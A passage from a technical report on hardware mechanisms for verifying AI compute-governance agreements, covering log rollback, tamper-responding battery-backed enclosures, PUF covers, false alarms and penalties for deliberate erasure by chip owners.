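A verifier may detect a rollback only after the hidden training run has finished, so detection deters an owner only if it has consequences. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt in itself, as in a financial audit. A treaty could go further and make a missing report a violation whatever the reason, so that the verifier would not have to prove what happened during the unreported period.

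Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could start with questions, perhaps through a standing commission like those in arms control, then investigate the site more closely and request more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Partial penalties would stop an owner from building a large violation out of many small gaps, each with a plausible excuse. A mild penalty would count all unexplained time as full use, so that hiding work never reduces the amount charged against a licensed total.

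None of this affects an owner with smuggled chips, who isn't accountable to the verifier. For that owner, the chip itself has to enforce any consequence. Petrie's security blocks stop unless they keep receiving licences, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Nvidia's monitoring service, by contrast, is optional, and Nvidia stresses that the software can't change how a GPU operates, so a failed check or a missing report has no effect on the chip.

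Automatic stops also make honest owners depend on the verifier. If the verifier's servers fail or it loses its signing keys, every chip it licenses stops when that chip's allowance runs out. Petrie recommends backing up the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. But longer licences let a dishonest owner hide more computation. A three-day allowance for 10,000 chips covers 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement, so that no single party could use the system as a weapon.

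### Isolated data centres

Remote reporting is poorly suited to data centres with no outside connection. For these sites, Shavit proposes keeping the hashes in nonvolatile memory on the chip, but leading AI chips lack this memory. Baker and colleagues also consider randomly timed queries that a chip must answer quickly to show that it is still running the right firmware, but they note that these may be impossible across an air gap.

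Petrie suggests sending the messages by satellite or on hand-carried storage devices when the network is down. At about 200 bytes each, reports from 10,000 chips total 2 megabytes, far too little data to smuggle out a large model's weights. A weekly trip would leave up to 6 × 10²⁴ operations exposed to rollback, so the verifier would probably want one every day or two.

Restarts are harder to handle than routine reports. A numbered licence can arrive before the chip needs it, and Petrie's firmware design would let owners of isolated chips apply for licences by email or through a website. The owner can request a nonce-based licence only after the chip has started, because the nonce doesn't exist until then. If the chips restart weekly and each exchange takes a day, the owner loses a seventh of the chips' working time. To avoid the wait, the site needs its own trusted device that keeps the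 latest log head when the power fails.

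## Battery-backed memory in tamper-responding enclosures

Banks have used hardware security modules since the 1990s. These modules keep their most valuable keys in SRAM, which a battery powers when the machine is off. A module erases the keys if the battery runs out or if sensors around the memory detect that someone has opened the enclosure. An accelerator could protect its log head the same way. Every process for making processors can also make SRAM, so the chip doesn't need embedded flash for this.

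### Running SRAM from a battery

Suppose the battery-backed memory holds the 316-bit record proposed for on-die MRAM. At the end of week 11, the record contains the number 11 and that week's log head. If the owner cuts the main power, puts back S₁₀ and restarts the accelerator, the root of trust rejects S₁₀ because the battery has preserved the record. The owner would have to change the record to get S₁₀ accepted, but any attempt to reach the memory should cut off the battery or set off a sensor. Either would erase the record, and the accelerator would then accept no file.

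The memory could hold the latest file's sealing key instead of the log head, as with a paired security chip. The key has to change at every save, because a fixed key would open both S₁₀ and S₁₁, and the memory would then add no protection against rollback.

SRAM doesn't wear out, so the chip can update the record after every log entry. A power cut then exposes only the work done since the last entry, rather than an hour's or a day's worth.

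### IBM's coprocessors

IBM has sold security modules of this type since 1997. IBM (2012) describes the 4765, a card for tasks such as digital signatures and financial transactions, in a published security policy. A mesh around the module detects penetration, and other sensors watch temperature and voltage. They stay active from the factory until the end of the card's life.

The 4765 keeps its core key in battery-backed memory that it can clear within microseconds. Its main private key is in ordinary storage, encrypted with the core key, so erasing the 256-bit core key makes the private key useless too. SRAM that holds the same bits for years can keep a trace of them in its transistors, so the card periodically inverts every bit. Very cold SRAM can keep its contents for a while after losing power, so the card treats extreme cold as an attack, even if someone cools only part of the module.

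The newer 4770 has two levels of response, which IBM (2023) sets out with the limits in this table.

| What the 4770 detects | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration of the mesh | Any | Erases its secrets permanently |
| Extreme temperature | Below –38°C or above 90°C | Erases its secrets permanently |
| Weak battery | Below 2.4 volts | Erases its secrets permanently |
| High voltage on the 5-volt supply | Above 6.28 volts | Erases its secrets permanently |
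| Temperature unsuitable for operation | Below 0°C or above 83°C | Stops until conditions return to normal |
| Moderate error on the 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 or above 5.89 volts | Stops until conditions return to normal |

After an erasure, the card never works again, because it can't start without the erased secrets. IBM's earlier models could restart after tampering without their old secrets, but IBM removed this ability from the 4765 onwards. A log module must also stay disabled after an erasure, because restarting it would give the owner an empty log.

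One such card could probably protect the eight accelerators in a server. Customers can load their own programs onto the 4765, and a verifier can send it a nonce and receive a signed status report. The accelerators would have to recognise the card by its key, as they would a TPM, and the verifier would have to control which programs the card accepts. The program would also need to keep the log heads inside the card, unlike the 4770's standard firmware, which keeps most of its sensitive state in encrypted files on the host computer, where the owner could roll them back.

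### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The 4765 and 4770 both have the highest rating, Level 4, under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The 4770's certificate, NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), had an end date of 21 September 2026. The certificate for the previous model, the 4769, is NIST's *Certificate #4079*, which is listed as historical because its term expired. The current standard is FIPS 140-3.

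At Level 3, FIPS 140-3 requires a module to erase its unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover or door. The module must also either respond to abnormal temperature and voltage or pass tests showing that these conditions don't compromise its security. At Level 4, the module must detect penetration from any direction, with or without external power, and erase those secrets immediately. It must also respond to abnormal temperature and voltage, without the option of passing tests instead, and its maker must protect it against induced faults, such as those caused by brief voltage changes.

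A Level 4 enclosure is therefore a good place to store the log head. But the rating is about protecting secrets, so the program inside still has to check that each log file is current.

### How long a battery lasts

A few hundred bits of SRAM take very little power. Small clock chips that also hold about that many bits typically draw around half a microampere from their backup battery. Thales' *Replacing the SafeNet Luna PCIe HSM Battery*, a guide for a hardware security module, lists an AA-sized, 1,650-milliampere-hour lithium cell. At that current, the cell would in theory last more than 350 years, so it would fail from age before the memory drained it.

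The sensors draw much more current. Over five years (43,800 hours) without external power, the same cell can supply an average of 38 microamperes. If the sensors and memory drew 100 microamperes, the cell would last 1.9 years, and at one milliampere it would last 69 days. The main supply can power them while the accelerator is on, so battery life matters mostly in storage and transport.

IBM puts the 4769's two coin cells on the card outside the secure module, where a technician can replace them. IBM's *Replacing coprocessor batteries* warns against removing either one without backup power, because any loss of power erases the protected memory. The technician therefore connects the card to a USB supply first. This design is convenient for a bank, but it would let an accelerator's owner erase the log by removing both batteries.

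O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the enclosure, or several layers of them. A large outer battery would supply most of the power and be easy to replace. If someone removed it, a smaller inner battery would keep the sensors and memory running long enough to fit a new one, and would trigger the erasure if nobody fitted one in time. A one-hour delay, for example, would leave time to correct a mistake during the battery change. They also suggest a capacitor that could still trigger the response if the batteries drained faster than expected.

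### Enclosing an AI chip

The most ambitious proposal for AI chips is flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would put each AI chip, or a group of them, in a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors the data going in and out. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would wipe the secrets on the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs statements about the chip's use. It could also blow many tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

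Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare ways to build the enclosure. Sensors could measure the capacitance of a conductor that winds through the walls, the resistance of a mesh, or how radio waves travel inside. They suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't disable them all at one point.

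Heat is the main difficulty. The 4769 uses at most about 23 watts, according to IBM (2021), whereas Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. They consider placing the wall between the chip and its cooling plate, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well, or farther out, where it has to let the coolant through. Air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. Liquid could enter through protected pipes, or circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. The temperature sensors would also need new limits, because IBM's cards erase their secrets if the temperature changes too quickly, and an accelerator that did this might destroy its own keys when a large job started.

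A bigger enclosure, around a server tray or a whole rack, is easier to design but makes repairs harder. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 has about a 2.5% chance of going a year without a failure, compared with about 66% for an enclosure of eight. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the enclosure after every failure.

A log doesn't need this cooling. The memory that holds the log head is the owner's easiest target, and it can sit in a small enclosure next to the accelerator, connected by an authenticated link. The accelerator's keys would remain less protected than in flexHEG, but the module could resemble the ones IBM already sells. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept 1–2% more cost in typical cases and 5% if regulation required it. For a $30,000 accelerator, that is $300 to $600 in typical cases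 and $1,500 under regulation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that destroy themselves after tampering as moderately feasible and one to five years away. But Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

### Proving that the power never failed

Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the chips powered continuously and storing their job certificates in ordinary memory. The verifier then has to check that the power never failed, and they describe two ways to do this.

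A verifier can check whether a chip has stayed powered in two ways. In the first, the chip logs the time since it last started. If it reports 100 hours one Monday and 268 hours the next, it has stayed on all week. In the second, the verifier sends the chip a password at start-up, and the chip keeps it only in volatile memory. If the chip can return the password a month later, it hasn't lost power. The password is encrypted when sent and when returned, so the owner never sees it.

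An owner who can speed up the chip's clock might defeat the first method by restarting the chip and letting the clock catch up. The password method doesn't depend on a clock, but encryption alone doesn't protect it from replay. If the verifier encrypts the password with the chip's permanent public key, the owner can record the message and send it again after a restart, and the chip will decrypt it and get the right password. To prevent this, the chip should pick a nonce at every start and accept only a message that contains the nonce and is signed by the verifier.

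The example accelerator restarts every week, so in ordinary memory it would lose both the password and the certificates 260 times in five years. If a battery powered only the small part of the memory that holds them, they would survive each restart. The password would then be the evidence the verifier needs that the battery-backed memory had never lost power.

### Enclosures that produce their own key

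Some enclosures work without a battery. B-TREPID, which Vincent Immler and colleagues presented in 2018, is a cover containing a fine conductive mesh. Manufacturing variations give every cover slightly different electrical properties. At start-up, a circuit measures these properties and derives a key from them, which decrypts the secrets inside. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function, or PUF.

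If someone drills through the cover while the device is off, the measurements change and the circuit can't reproduce the key. O'Gara and colleagues explain that once the device has its key, the same circuit can monitor the cover and erase the decrypted data if it detects an attack. The device is also much simpler to ship and store because it has no battery to run down.

Petrie and Aarne note that producing the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure still needs active sensors while it is on. They add that losing the key may not stop someone from using the accelerator. If the key only decrypts firmware that is the same on every chip, one leaked copy would be enough to get all of them running.

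A PUF enclosure doesn't prevent rollback by itself, because an undamaged cover gives the same key in week 12 as in week 10. The chip will therefore still open S₁₀, just as a chip with only a fixed key in its fuses would.

The enclosure becomes useful when it also contains rewritable memory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting standard flash in a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply. The flash would hold the latest log head, and the owner couldn't replace it without damaging the cover and losing the signing key. Flash rated for 100,000 cycles, such as Winbond's serial flash, could take hourly saves for five years. This would give an isolated site freshness and protection from tampering, with no battery to maintain.

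### False alarms and shipping

Sensors that erase a log within microseconds can also erase it by mistake. Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM Battery* warns that a static shock can, in rare cases, delete everything in the module. Removing the Luna card from a computer counts as tampering, whereas IBM's 4765 only records a warning when removed.

O'Gara and colleagues note that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If one enclosure in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a training run on 10,000 accelerators would lose one about every five weeks. At one in a hundred, it would lose one every three or four days.

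The cost of a false alarm depends on what it disables. Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand per year. If every alarm destroyed an accelerator, the owner would lose 100 accelerators a year, worth $3 million, or 0.1% of the fleet's price. If only the log module failed, a workshop could pair the accelerator with a new module under the verifier's supervision. Thales' *Replacing the Luna PCIe HSM 7 Battery* describes an even milder response, in which the module treats a flat battery as tampering but can resume work with a new battery. A log module could do this only if the verifier first supplied the last log head that the verifier had received.

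Transport is risky because the sensors have to stay on. IBM allows the 4769 to be shipped at –34°C to 60°C but stored no colder than 1°C, so an unheated warehouse in winter could be too cold. For the older 4764, IBM's *POWER7 information* specifies an insulated box with gel packs. O'Gara and colleagues compare these kinds of precautions to refrigerated transport for frozen goods. Before moving a used accelerator, the owner should send the verifier its latest log head, so that the verifier already has anything an accident in transit might erase.

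### Erasing a log on purpose

A bank wants its security module to erase keys at any sign of possible tampering, because losing a key does less harm than having it stolen. An accelerator's owner, however, might want the erasure to happen. IBM's 4765 has an external wire that a customer can remove to destroy the card's secrets before sending it for repair. The card also accepts a signed self-destruct command, but customers can't create one without IBM's help.

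A log module shouldn't have an external wire that can trigger erasure, and it probably shouldn't accept an erase command either. In flexHEG, the tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which also protects honest owners from sabotage. But the owner can still cause erasure by draining the battery, chilling the module or drilling into it, and no enclosure can prevent all of these.

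However, the accelerator can make erasure expensive by permanently shutting down afterwards, so that each erasure costs the owner a $30,000 chip. With daily reports to the verifier, one erasure hides at most a day's work, so hiding 10²⁵ operations would mean destroying about 116,000 accelerators, worth $3.5 billion. With monthly reports, it would mean destroying about 3,900, worth $116 million, which a government might pay. If a workshop could replace the log module, each erasure would cost far less, and the verifier would have to rely more on frequent reports and penalties.

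The module also doesn't have to erase the log head, because it isn't secret. The module could keep a signed copy in flash inside the enclosure and erase only its keys. If a flat battery or extreme cold triggered the erasure, inspectors could open the undamaged enclosure and read the copy. An owner who wanted to replace the copy with an older one would have to cut through the mesh first, and inspectors could see the damage.

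A verifier shouldn't treat a single erased module as proof of cheating. It should collect the module and find out what triggered the response. IBM's 4765 records the type of event and switches to diagnostic software after an erasure, so investigators can examine it without taking it apart and destroying the evidence. Regular reports could also include the battery voltage and temperature, so that an owner couldn't plausibly claim that a battery reported healthy one day had run down by the next.

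If false alarms erase the memory of one module in a thousand each year, a cluster of 10,000 modules should have about ten erasures a year. If thirty occur in one month and inspectors can't confirm a common cause, such as a bad batch of batteries or a cooling failure, the verifier should suspect deliberate erasure and assume that each erased module has been in full use since its last report.
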